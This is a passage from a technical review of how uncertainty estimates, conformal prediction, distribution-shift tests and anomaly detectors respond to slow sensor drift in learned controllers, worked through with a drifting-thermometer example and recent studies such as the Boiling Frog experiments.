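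This is good evidence that an ensemble can react to a mixture of sensor faults, but weak evidence about slow drift. Noise and vibration accompanied the drift at every strength, and either could have caused the rise. The drift-free star trackers might have helped by making the combination of inputs look unusual, though an analysis of the inputs' influence on the predictions found that the star trackers had almost none. The paper also describes the degraded data as excluded from training, but later says that the ensembles were retrained with them.

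Windmann and colleagues tested faults one at a time in their forecasting benchmark. Its four datasets cover air quality in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and freeway traffic. Each model receives 96 hours of readings and forecasts the next 6 or 96 hours. They corrupt the input readings but score the forecasts against the original future values, so any increase in error comes from the fault.

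Each of the eight faults has a severity drawn at random between none and a maximum. At its maximum, drift reaches 0.75 of a channel's standard deviation in half of the eligible channels. For thermometer A, that would be 1.5 °C, its error on day 75. The stuck-sensor fault can freeze a channel for almost the entire 96 hours. Noise did the most damage on the air-quality and turbine data, while frozen or missing readings tended to do the most damage on the other two datasets.

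Averaging an ensemble's forecasts reduced the error under the most damaging fault on all four datasets. But the ratio of faulty to fault-free error hardly changed, moving by between −0.023 and +0.007 on average. The ensembles were more accurate in general but about as sensitive to faults as single models. The benchmark does not score how much the members' forecasts differ, so we can't tell from it whether disagreement between them would have warned of a fault.

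### Supplying the size of the sensor error

Errors-in-variables models add the missing term for sensor error. Martin and Elster's version draws many plausible true values around the reading, passes each one through the network, and adds the resulting variation to the uncertainty. For a nearly linear rule, the added standard deviation is the slope times σₓ, the assumed standard deviation of the sensor's error. Sensor A's noise of 0.2 °C when healthy therefore adds 1 point.

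The method needs a value for σₓ. When Martin and Elster tried to learn σₓ together with the network, it often shrank to zero. They instead fixed the ratio between input and output noise before training, and the user has to choose that ratio.

If an engineer set σₓ to 1 °C on day 50, the interval would be wide enough to include the correct valve setting, but its centre would still be 5 points too high. By day 100, σₓ would have to be 2 °C. To keep setting σₓ correctly, the engineer would already have to know that A was drifting.

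*Unified Uncertainties* (Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and Zullich, 2024) calculates how input uncertainty passes through a network to its output, and recommends the approach when the amount of input uncertainty is known. Even then, the output may not reflect it. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2025) tests networks that receive both a measurement and its standard deviation. On a small artificial classification task, raising the stated standard deviation at test time increased the output uncertainty of ensembles and of Flipout, a method that represents each weight as a probability distribution. It hardly changed the output uncertainty of Monte Carlo dropout and two other methods.

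Calibration records can show how large the error is. *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) models how each sensor's calibration changes over time and uses the uncertainty of the predictions to decide when to recalibrate the sensor. A Gaussian process suits this task because it can take time as its input, so its variance grows with the time since the last calibration, even if the readings look normal.

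### Conformal prediction under drift

Conformal prediction puts an interval around a model's output using the model's errors on held-out data. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes a split version, in which engineers fit the model and then sort its absolute errors on the held-out examples from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, the interval extends on each side of the prediction by the error about 90% of the way up the list. This coverage is guaranteed for any model, provided that the held-out and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

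Drift breaks this condition because later examples have larger errors. In the valve example, the 90% interval always extends 3.3 points either side of the prediction. Its coverage of the setting that the operators would choose falls to 74% on day 20, 20% on day 50 and almost zero by day 100.

Barber and colleagues prove a limit on the loss of coverage:

loss ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight given to held-out example i, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the sequence of errors and the same sequence with example i and the new example swapped. Giving recent examples more weight keeps the limit low when the data change slowly. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to 90%. But the weighted version needs recent correct answers, which a plant may not have.

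Prediction sets can keep their target coverage under real sensor drift. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) uses 13,910 gas-sensor recordings divided into ten consecutive batches. Models trained and calibrated on batches 1 to 7 predicted which of six gases was present in later batches. Each prediction was a set of candidate gases, and the target coverage was 90%, meaning that 90% of the sets should include the correct gas. Coverage was 91.1% in batch 9 and 91.3% in batch 10. A correction meant to account for the shift made the sets smaller but reduced coverage to 74.0% and 83.0%.

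The training batches already contained months of ageing, which may explain why the uncorrected method held up. The data also cannot isolate sensor drift. *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (2021), which tested model confidence on the same data earlier, notes that the recordings combine ageing sensors with outside influences.

Adaptive conformal methods adjust the interval as they go. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the miss rate that the interval aims for after every outcome:

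αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the desired long-run miss rate, γ is a step size, and errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and their step size of 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and widens the next interval, while each success raises αₜ by 0.0005. After 23 misses in a row, αₜ falls below zero and the interval becomes infinitely wide.

The long-run miss rate is guaranteed to approach the target α however the data change. But with these settings and one outcome a day, the average miss rate is guaranteed to be within 5 percentage points of α only after almost ten years. The method usually adapts much faster.

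The update requires the true outcome. If operators keep recording correct settings from a reference thermometer, the intervals will widen as A drifts, but comparing A with the reference would reveal the drift directly. If the plant instead forecasts the tank's temperature from A and checks each forecast against A's next reading, the forecast and the reading will contain almost the same error. The recorded miss rate will then stay near 10% and the interval will stay narrow, while its centre moves steadily away from the true temperature.

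Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, name sensor malfunctions among the causes of wrong feedback and calculate how much harm it can do. Over a long run, the gap between the actual and desired miss rates is at most

|G₀₁ − G₁₀| / T + max(αG₁₀, (1 − α)G₀₁) / T

T is the number of outcomes, G₀₁ counts successes wrongly recorded as misses, and G₁₀ counts misses wrongly recorded as successes. If the two kinds of mistake are equally common, the first part cancels. A drifting sensor that supplies both the input and the outcome mostly makes the second kind of mistake. If it does so on 70% of days, the limit is 77 percentage points, which gives almost no protection.

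*Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) found that random label errors can raise or lower coverage, depending on the size of the prediction sets. In one of the image-classification tests by Wang and colleagues, randomly flipped feedback made the sets too large, so coverage rose above its target. Wang and colleagues propose a filter that corrects the feedback when the interval's threshold leaves the range of possible scores. But if a drifting sensor also supplies the feedback, the threshold can stay within that range, and the filter would not correct anything.

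### Uncertainty as a drift monitor

Several researchers nevertheless propose using uncertainty to detect drift, mainly because correct answers often arrive late or never. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (Rajput, Lin and colleagues, 2025) suggests raising an alarm when a model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold set from past performance. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) compares four uncertainty methods as inputs to ADWIN, an algorithm that monitors a data stream for changes. This approach uses rising uncertainty as a proxy for a rising error rate.

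The proposal suits changes that take a model into unfamiliar conditions. Rajput and colleagues distinguish data shifts with measured causes, such as new settings for the particle beam, from shifts with unmeasured causes, such as ageing equipment. Beam settings outside the training range should raise the uncertainty of a model that receives them as inputs. In a plant, a new product that runs at 85 °C would have the same effect.

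Uncertainty can also respond to drift when the tank's temperature varies independently of A. On day 50, the average squared spread of the straight-line ensemble is about 12% above normal. That increase is far too small to notice on one day, but averaging over many days could reveal it.

The weakness appears when the relation between input and correct output changes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a model may then remain confident in predictions that have become wrong. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) demonstrates the extreme case with loan data, changing which borrowers defaulted but leaving the information about them untouched. In all ten time periods, every monitor that worked without outcomes necessarily gave exactly the same score as before, because its inputs had not changed.

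A tank under integral control comes close to that extreme. The controller holds A's reading near 70 °C, so the ensemble's spread stays near 0.10 points while the tank gets colder.

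## Do distribution-shift tests on whole windows of data escape the problem?

A test on whole windows of data can find drift that single-reading detectors miss, because 30 readings hold much more evidence of a small, lasting error than one reading does. Its success depends mostly on the reference period. If the reference period moves forward with the data, it contains the drift too, and the difference between it and the window being tested stays small.

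Comparing windows is a common way to monitor deployed machine-learning models because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers for their inputs. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* describes a typical setup, in which the software compares each input's recent distribution with its distribution in the training data and alerts the user when a test statistic or distance score exceeds a threshold. Statistical tests of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution are called two-sample tests.

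### Three ways to compare two windows

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test works on one input at a time. For every value x it takes the share of readings at or below x in each window, F₁(x) and F₂(x). Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Some gap always arises by chance, and *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) explains that this chance gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. With 30 readings in each window, it is typically about 0.2, and a test with a 1% false-positive rate requires a gap of about 0.42 to report a shift. If thermometer A's average has risen by 0.6 °C between the windows, the true gap is only 0.12.

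Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare many inputs at once. It uses a kernel k, which measures how similar two inputs are, and compares the similarity within each window with the similarity between windows:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ come from one window, and y and y′ from the other. If both windows have the same distribution, the terms cancel except for random variation. To set the threshold, the software pools the readings, splits them at random many times and recalculates MMD for each split. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking data, says that MMD with a suitable kernel can detect any difference between distributions. But the computing time for MMD grows with the square of the sample size, and the user must choose how quickly similarity falls with distance.

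The third approach trains a classifier to tell the two windows apart and tests it on readings held back from training. If the windows have the same distribution, the number of correct answers is distributed like the number of heads in fair coin tosses. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) uses this comparison. With 30 held-back readings and a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier needs at least 22 correct answers to detect a shift. For a rise of 0.6 °C in A, even the best possible classifier would average only 17.

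Adding a second thermometer helps a classifier that receives both A and B, because it can use the difference between them. It can then be right on about 81% of days, or 24 out of 30. Separate KS tests on A and B would not benefit, because each test uses only one sensor's readings.

### Sliding and fixed references

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of online retail data, uses two kinds of reference. A moving reference covers the period just before the current window, while a fixed reference always covers the same period before any change.

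Suppose an engineer compares A's average over the last 30 days with its average over the 30 days before. Once both windows lie within the drift, the expected difference is 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 °C, however long the drift lasts. The standard error of the difference is 2.01 × √(2/30) = 0.52 °C, so the expected z value is about 1.2, below the 2.58 required by a two-sided test with a 1% false-positive rate.

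A fixed reference of 400 healthy days gives a very different result:

| Comparison for the last 30 days | Expected difference | Expected z | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous 30 days, any time from day 60 | 0.6 °C | 1.2 | 8% |
| Fixed reference, day 50 | 0.7 °C | 1.9 | 24% |
| Fixed reference, day 100 | 1.7 °C | 4.5 | 97% |

The fixed-reference test has a 50% chance of raising an alarm by about day 64, when A reads 1.3 °C high. On day 50 it has a 24% chance, compared with 2% for the distance score on a single reading.

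Longer windows also help when the reference window slides. For a constant error, z grows with the square root of the window length, so a window four times as long doubles z. For steady drift, z grows faster because longer windows also lie further apart in time. With 60-day windows, the difference is 1.2 °C, z is 3.3 and the chance of an alarm is 76%. But two windows of drift take 120 days to collect, and A then reads 2.4 °C high. A drift ten times slower would need windows of about 280 days for the same z, and seasonal changes in the tank could easily hide the drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) also notes that large windows can miss rapid changes.

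The choice of reference is often a software setting. Microsoft recommends training data as the reference for changes in a model's inputs, but the ready-made setup in its *Monitor the performance of models deployed to production* uses recent production data. One of Microsoft's examples compares the last 7 days with the 24 days before them. With these windows, the expected difference for sensor A would be 0.31 °C and z only 0.4. The test would raise an alarm 1.5% of the time, hardly more than the 1% expected from a healthy sensor.

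With a fixed reference, if the plant decides to run the tank at 72 °C instead of 70 °C, the test will raise an alarm in almost every window from then on, just as it would if A had a lasting error of 2 °C. With a sliding reference, the alarms stop once both windows lie after the change. A fixed reference also doesn't help much if a controller holds A's reading at its setpoint, because A's average then hardly changes.

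### How retraining absorbs drift

Teams often retrain a model after its inputs change and use the new training data as the reference. If they do this every 30 days with the latest 30 days of data, the fixed reference becomes a sliding one. After a year, A reads about 7 °C high, but the expected difference in each monthly comparison is never above 0.6 °C. With a 1% false-positive rate, the monthly tests would produce roughly one alarm in that year, which an engineer could easily dismiss as chance.

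Retraining less often makes the drift easier to detect. If the team retrains every 90 days on the latest 90 days of data, the difference between the reference and the last 30 days reaches 2.4 °C just before the next retraining, and the test would almost certainly raise an alarm. But each retraining still moves the reference about 1.8 °C further from the true temperature. Adaptive PCA models carry a similar risk because they also update their definition of normal operation.

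Retraining also changes what the controller does. Suppose A reads 2 °C high, and operators with an accurate reference thermometer supply the correct valve settings. The retrained controller learns to open the valve to 50% when A reads 72 °C, which is right for a tank at 70 °C. When a technician later recalibrates A, it reads 70 °C for a tank at 70 °C, and the controller opens the valve to 40% instead of the correct 50%. If the new training data instead contain the old controller's actions, retraining copies its mistakes.

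*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the population a model serves from faults in how its data are recorded. Both can shift the inputs in the same way, but a recording fault, such as a drifting thermometer, needs repair.

### Repeated tests and correlated readings

A false-positive rate of 1% applies to a single test. Twelve independent monthly tests would produce at least one false alarm in 11% of healthy years. Running them on 50 sensors would produce about six false alarms a year. *Failing Loudly* (2018) uses KS tests with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-positive rate among the inputs. For 50 sensors, this raises the required z from 2.58 to 3.72. The fixed-reference test on A then reaches a 50% chance of an alarm around day 85 instead of day 64.

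Correlation between readings causes more false alarms, because 30 correlated readings contain less information than the 30 independent ones assumed so far. The nominal 1% test against the fixed reference would raise a false alarm in about 13% of healthy windows if the correlation between consecutive days were 0.5, and in about 35% if it were 0.8.

Frequent sampling makes this worse. Thirty days of readings taken every 30 seconds give 86,400 values. A test that treats them as independent would flag a difference of 0.025 °C, which ordinary weather could cause. Even with independent samples, a large enough window makes trivial differences statistically significant. DataEval therefore calculates one of its tests as if no window held more than 75 samples, so a shift must reach about 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.4 °C for A, for the test to flag it.

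### Conformal test martingales

Conformal test martingales are designed for repeated testing. They treat monitoring as a series of fair bets against the claim that the data are exchangeable, the condition that ordinary conformal prediction also needs. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe a version that works as follows for A:

1. Each day, the software calculates p, the share of readings so far that are lower than today's, with ties broken at random. If the readings are exchangeable, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.
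2. It multiplies its betting capital by 1 + ε(p − 0.5). With ε = 1 it bets on high readings, so p = 0.9 multiplies the capital by 1.4 and p = 0.1 multiplies it by 0.6. With ε = −1 it bets on low readings, and with ε = 0 it does not bet.
3. It starts with one unit of capital divided equally among the three choices, and every day it redistributes 1% of the total equally among them.
4. It raises an alarm if the total reaches 100.

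While the data are exchangeable, the bets are fair, so the capital does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

By a rough calculation, capital would typically reach 100 around day 85 of the drift, assuming the software ranks A's readings against a long healthy record and starts betting when the drift begins. The fixed-reference test has an even chance of raising an alarm three weeks earlier, but each test has its own 1% chance of a false positive.

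Vovk and colleagues tested the method on wine data by training models on white wines and then switching abruptly to red. With a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), the median delay was 70 wines when the score included whether the model's error was positive or negative, and 222 when it included only the error's size. In some runs the capital stopped growing because the red wines had become "a new normal" among the examples used for ranking. Slow drift can enter those examples in the same way.

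Capital also shrinks during long healthy periods, which delays the response to a later fault. Vovk and colleagues address this with versions of CUSUM and a related procedure, which compare current capital with its earlier values.

In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) instead bet on a classifier's predictions. The classifier receives one old and one new sample and predicts which is newer, and the software keeps retraining it as data arrive. Each correct prediction multiplies the betting capital by 1.46, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. In simulations of an aircraft taxiing as daylight faded, the method raised an alarm after 14 evening images on average. The earlier conformal method took 161 and missed the change in 34 of 100 trials. When there was no change, the new method raised 2 false alarms in 300 trials.

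Those images contain far more evidence of a change than A's readings do. The capital tends to grow only if the classifier is right more than 62% of the time. No classifier can be right that often from A's readings alone until about day 43, when the error reaches 0.87 °C.

The guarantee still depends on exchangeability. Luo and colleagues take one image from each run because images within a run are strongly correlated. A thermometer in a continuously operating plant has no separate runs, and a change of season breaks exchangeability even without a fault. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces unnecessary alarms by reweighting past data to account for mild changes in the inputs. Early drift in A could look like one of these changes, and the reweighting might then delay the alarm. Correct valve settings from an independent source would help, because drift also changes the relation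 between A's reading and the correct setting.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

A statistically clear shift may do no harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on 14 datasets, seven of which contained shifts that barely reduced a model's accuracy or even improved it. An MMD test detected six of the seven harmful shifts in at least 91% of trials, but it also raised an alarm in every trial on five of the seven harmless ones. On one of those five datasets, which contained income data, the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 percentage points.

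Nguyen and colleagues show that the loss of accuracy depends only on how many inputs move into the region where the model makes mistakes, while a test on the inputs responds to movement anywhere. Their detector gave fewer false alarms but still reacted to some harmless shifts. They assume the correct answer for each input stays the same. Sensor drift breaks that assumption because it makes the controller wrong on readings it used to handle correctly. Nguyen and colleagues exclude such changes, along with engineering errors, from their method's scope.

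Estimating how much a model's performance has dropped without correct answers also requires knowing why the data changed. Leest and colleagues simulated a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. In one case customers really became less active, and in another a database fault recorded active customers as inactive. A common method, which reweights old, labelled data to resemble the new inputs, estimated the model's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) to within 0.01 when behaviour had changed. After the database fault, its estimate was off by 0.16, while assuming that performance had not changed gave an error of 0.09.

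*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines harm directly, as an excessive rise in the model's average loss since deployment. This average would respond late to drift. The valve error from A grows steadily, so the average squared error since the drift began is only a third of today's squared error.

The harm also depends on which input changes. Suppose the controller also receives the building's temperature, which normally varies by 5 °C and moves the valve by only 0.1 percentage points per degree. A heatwave that warms the building by 10 °C moves the valve by 1 point, whereas a 1 °C drift in A moves it by 5 points, even though the heatwave is a shift four times as large relative to each input's normal variation.

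### A bound from sensitivity and drift speed

Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, combines these two quantities, the speed of the change and the model's sensitivity to it, for a model that no one retrains:

Var(r) ≤ (β²T / π²) ∫₀ᵀ E‖J(Xₜ)Ẋₜ‖² dt

r is the model's expected loss at each moment, and Var(r) is its variance over a deployment of length T. Xₜ is the input at time t, and Ẋₜ is its rate of change. The Jacobian J gives the change in the model's output for a small change in each input. β limits how fast the loss can change relative to the output.

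To apply this to A, suppose the tank stays at exactly 70 °C and the sensor has no noise. The controller's sensitivity is 5 points per degree and the drift is 0.02 °C a day, so the valve setting moves by 0.1 points a day. Over 100 days the valve error grows from 0 to 10 points. The variance of the error over that period is 8.3, and the bound with β = 1 is 10.1.

The theorem assumes that inputs change continuously with a finite average squared speed, that the loss changes smoothly enough for small changes to add up, and that the loss never changes more than β times as fast as the model's output. The last condition can fail if the inputs move to a region where the outcomes are different. Landers adds a remainder term for that case. In simulations designed to include this case, the original bound failed in all 400 runs of models trained to be insensitive to drift, while the bound with the remainder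 term held.

The theorem applies only when the relation between inputs and correct outputs is fixed. In a real tank whose temperature varies, thermometer drift changes that relation, so a reading of 71 °C comes to require a different valve setting. The bound also depends on the square of the speed, and ordinary variation counts as movement. Because A's day-to-day changes are 140 times as large as the drift, they would make the bound about 20,000 times larger. Even then, the bound limits only how much the loss varies, so a controller that is equally bad throughout satisfies it easily.

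Landers uses the theory to train models that respond less to expected drift. The main test uses the same family of gas-sensor recordings as the conformal prediction study in the previous section, with 16 sensors over three years. The models were trained on batches 1 and 2, with settings chosen using batches 3 to 5, and tested on identifying five gases in batches 6 to 10. Training penalised sensitivity along four estimated directions of drift across the 128 inputs.

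| Training method | Average loss | Variance of loss between batches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.15 | 0.65 | 58% |
| Penalty on the four drift directions | 1.24 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Equal penalty in all directions | 1.27 | 0.02 | 50% |
| Strong penalty on drift directions, weak elsewhere | 0.99 | 0.18 | 66% |

The standard model was confidently wrong often enough that its loss exceeded 1.61, the loss of a model that gives all five gases equal probability. Penalising four random directions barely helped, and the average loss was 2.12. This is good evidence that knowing the direction of drift makes a model more robust, although the mix of gas concentrations also changed between batches.

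That knowledge came from batches 1 to 5, in which the sensors were already ageing and technicians had exposed them to known gases at known concentrations. A plant that can expose thermometer A to known temperatures can measure the thermometer's drift directly. In a simulation, an error of 20 degrees in the assumed direction increased the variance of the loss by 39%, and a direction at right angles to the true one increased it about 30-fold.

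Landers also proposes a monitoring score, the squared speed of the window average multiplied by the model's squared sensitivity in that direction. Averaged over two or three windows, it correlated at 0.31 to 0.35 with the next squared change in loss on data about air quality and a city's power use. The score compares consecutive windows, as the sliding test does. For A, with 30-day windows, ordinary variation adds an error of about 0.017 °C a day to the estimated speed, nearly as much as the drift itself. Because A drifts at a constant speed, the expected score is the same in the third month as in the twelfth, while the valve error keeps growing.

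## What happened when learned controllers were tested with gradual corruption?

In simulation, learned controllers have failed under gradually corrupted readings before any detector raised an alarm. But few experiments test a drifting sensor directly. Other experiments use errors that persist without growing, or change the machine while its sensors stay accurate.

Most of these experiments report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen score from a faulty period is higher than a randomly chosen score from a normal period. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

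### Early tests with persistent sensor errors

In 2024, one of the strongest detectors for controllers trained by reinforcement learning was the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). It predicts the machine's next state from its current state and the controller's action, then scores the gap between the prediction and the next reading. To test it, Nasvytis and colleagues trained controllers with independent random noise on their observations. At a random moment in each test run, they made the errors persist from one step to the next without making the noise stronger. In one version, each error was 0.95 times the previous one plus a fresh random part, so an error took about 20 steps to shrink to a third of its size.

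Across 18 settings in three simulated tasks, PEDM's average AUROC was 0.59, not much better than guessing. The team's own detector, DEXTER, averaged 0.83. DEXTER calculates many statistics from the last ten readings of each sensor, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values, and looks for unusual combinations.

These results support the argument that a one-step prediction hides an error shared by consecutive readings. But the noise in these tests keeps returning towards zero, unlike drift, which keeps growing. A ten-step window is also too short for slow drift. In ten daily readings, thermometer A from the two-thermometer example drifts by about 0.2 °C, a tenth of the tank's normal variation.

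An earlier benchmark, *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021), included sensor drift among its faults. It used seven simulated tasks, with 1,000 faulty runs for each task and type of fault. To simulate drift, Danesh and Fern added noise to at most a fifth of the sensors and increased it during each run. This lowered the controllers' scores by 12% to 39% in the six tasks with positive scores, so the drift did harm without causing immediate failure.

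When the detector predicted one step ahead, its AUROC was clearly lower for drift than for other sensor faults. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead improved it, because the sensor's error had more time to grow between the prediction and the reading. For thermometer A, predicting 20 days ahead instead of one would increase the drift in the comparison from 0.02 °C to 0.4 °C, but the tank's normal variation would still hide it on most days.

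Danesh and Fern used CUSUM to turn the scores into alarms. The alarm came about five steps after the fault began, averaged over all types of sensor fault, but the detectors also raised alarms on about 13% of normal steps. A detector that raised alarms at random on 13% of steps would take about eight steps on average to raise one, so the short delay is weak evidence of good detection. With one decision every 30 seconds, a 13% false alarm rate would produce about 370 false alarms a day.

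### The Boiling Frog experiments

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested steadily growing observation errors more directly. Hong used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, to train controllers for four simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The robots were HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs) and Ant (four legs). For each robot, Hong also trained a neural network to predict the next observation from the current observation and action. The detectors monitored the network's squared prediction error.

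Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the first 300 served as a fault-free reference period. After that, Hong added an error to the velocity readings in a fixed direction:

error after t steps of drift = ε × t

Here ε is the intensity, or the drift added at each step. Hong tried 16 intensities between 0.0001 and 0.5, with 80 runs for each condition, and compared three families of detectors:

- The Doubt Index smooths the prediction error and raises an alarm if it stays far enough above its reference level for a set number of steps.
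- The variance detector looks for prediction errors that vary unusually much over 50 steps.
- The percentile detector compares prediction errors, without smoothing, with the 95th or 99th percentile of the reference period.

Hong reports that for all three families, the share of runs with an alarm rose steeply from near zero to near 100% as the drift became faster. The drift rate at which this rise occurred depended on the robot and the detector's settings. The table gives the range of these rates for the Doubt Index and the total error that drift at those rates would reach by the end of a full run, in the simulator's units.

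| Robot | Threshold intensity | Error after 700 steps of drift |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.21–2.8 |
| Hopper | 0.007–0.012 | 4.9–8.4 |
| Walker2d | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.21–2.1 |
| Ant | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |

Hong interprets drift below the threshold as being absorbed into normal variation. But a steadily growing error would eventually become large at any intensity, and these runs stop after 700 steps of drift. A miss therefore means only that the detector raised no alarm in those 700 steps, and longer runs would probably lower the threshold.

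A threshold of this kind depends on the length of the test. Thermometer A's average reading, for example, leaves the range that contains 99% of healthy readings once the error reaches 5.2 °C. To reach that error, the thermometer would have to drift by 0.052 °C a day in a 100-day test, but only 0.0052 °C a day in a 1,000-day test.

Within three of the four tasks, a simple formula based on the Doubt Index's settings explained 89% to 97% of the variation in its threshold. A single formula for all four tasks explained only 45%. Hopper had the highest threshold even though its prediction model had the smallest normal prediction error of the four, 0.002. A detector's threshold on one machine is therefore a poor guide to its threshold on another.

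Hong also varied the size of the prediction network, using layers of 128, 512 or 1,024 units, and found essentially the same thresholds. Hong attributes this to the Doubt Index measuring prediction error relative to its normal spread, which shrinks as the model improves. This argument works only if the effect of the drift shrinks in proportion. The comparison may also have been too coarse to reveal a difference. On HalfCheetah, the largest network reduced the normal squared error from 0.254 to 0.145, which made a typical error about a quarter smaller. Hong spaced the tested intensities by a factor of about 1.8 on average, though more closely near the expected thresholds.

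### A robot that fell before the alarm

At an intensity of 0.05, Hopper fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector raised an alarm. Those 25 steps last a fifth of a second in simulated time, and the error had reached only 1.25. Hong estimates that the detectors need about 50 steps of drifting data, so they had too little time to respond.

However, Hopper was already unstable. It fell in about half the runs with almost no drift, and in more than 99% of runs at nearly all intensities. The result is good evidence that a controller can fail before a detector responds, but it doesn't show how often a stable controller would. HalfCheetah and Ant did not fall before the alarm in this way.

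The missing alarms also conflict with Hong's general description, in which the detection rate rises to nearly 100% above the threshold. No Hopper run produced an alarm at an intensity of 0.05, which is at least four times Hopper's threshold. In a fragile task, faster drift can make detection less likely because it ends the run sooner.

False alarms also complicate the results. When Hong applied CUSUM to the prediction errors, the false-positive rate was above 95% without any drift. Hong attributes this to prediction errors that are unstable even in healthy runs. On Walker2d, the main detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of runs at an intensity of 0.0001, which Hong treats as practically zero. That isn't quite a fault-free test, because 0.0001 is also the lowest detection threshold on Ant.

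After subtracting these false alarms, Hong estimates a threshold of about 0.002 for Walker2d. But Hong also reports that no detector did meaningfully better than chance on Walker2d at 0.003, where drift should be easy to tell from normal running if the threshold is right. The threshold therefore needs to be retested with a true zero-drift control.

### Is oscillating drift undetectable?

Hong's boldest claim concerns errors that rise and fall. In a second set of runs, the velocity readings received an error of

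ε × sin(2π × 0.01 × t)

which completes a cycle every 100 steps. Detection rates stayed close to zero for every robot, detector and intensity. Hong concludes that periodic drift is fundamentally invisible to detectors based on prediction error because positive and negative errors cancel over each cycle.

Linear drift is a poor comparison because its errors are much larger. For the same ε, the linear error grows to 700 × ε, while the oscillating error never exceeds ε. In Hong's HalfCheetah runs at an intensity of 0.01, the linear error reached 7 by the end, while the oscillating error peaked at 0.01. The prediction error had about 200 times its normal power under linear drift, but 0.8 times under oscillating drift.

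The explanation also has a mathematical problem. The detectors monitor squared errors, and squares don't cancel. If n is the normal prediction error and s is the part added by the sensor fault, then

(n + s)² = n² + 2ns + s²

Over a full cycle, the middle term can average to zero, but s² is never negative. An oscillation in s with a peak of 0.5 adds 0.125 to the average squared error. That would be very visible on Hopper, where the normal squared error is 0.002.

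The detector may have missed the oscillation because its prediction network also receives corrupted readings. If the network carries most of the error forward into its prediction, the difference between the prediction and the next reading mainly reflects how much the error changed in one step. Even at the highest intensity, the oscillating error changes by at most 0.031 per step, which adds less than 0.001 to the squared prediction error. The detector can miss a linear drift for the same reason, until the corrupted readings move so far from the training data that the network predicts badly. A large enough oscillation should eventually cause bad predictions too.

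The Ant results best support Hong's claim. The most sensitive Doubt Index settings began to detect linear drift that reached only 0.07 by the end of a run, while an oscillation that peaked at 0.5 went undetected. On Hopper, however, the linear error had to reach at least 4.9 to be detected, almost ten times the largest oscillation Hong tried. The Walker2d results give a different reason for doubt. Detectors that gave false alarms in 12% to 44% of nearly drift-free runs should also have given some alarms during the oscillation.

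The experiment therefore shows that small oscillations went undetected, but not whether larger ones would too. A fair test would give both kinds of drift the same average squared size. To match a linear drift of 0.004 per step over 700 steps, an oscillation would need a peak of about 2.3.

### Gradual change in a simulated lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench, the lunar-lander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, compares eight detectors on nine kinds of fault. The team fitted the detectors on 30 normal runs of one trained controller and tested each fault in 20 further runs. Every run lasted 500 steps, and each fault started a third of the way through.

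In the gradual-drift test, the simulator multiplied each change in the lander's state by a factor that grew from 1 over 200 steps and then stayed constant. At the highest severity, the lander would move 2.5 times as far in a step as it should. The sensors stayed accurate, but the lander itself responded differently to the controller's actions, which gives PEDM more to detect than a drifting sensor would.

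Of the prediction models, PEDM detected gradual drift best, with an AUROC of 0.869. CUSUM averaged 0.495 over all nine faults, slightly worse than guessing. The benchmark's version of CUSUM accumulated deviations in the lander's recorded state, which also changes a lot during a normal descent.

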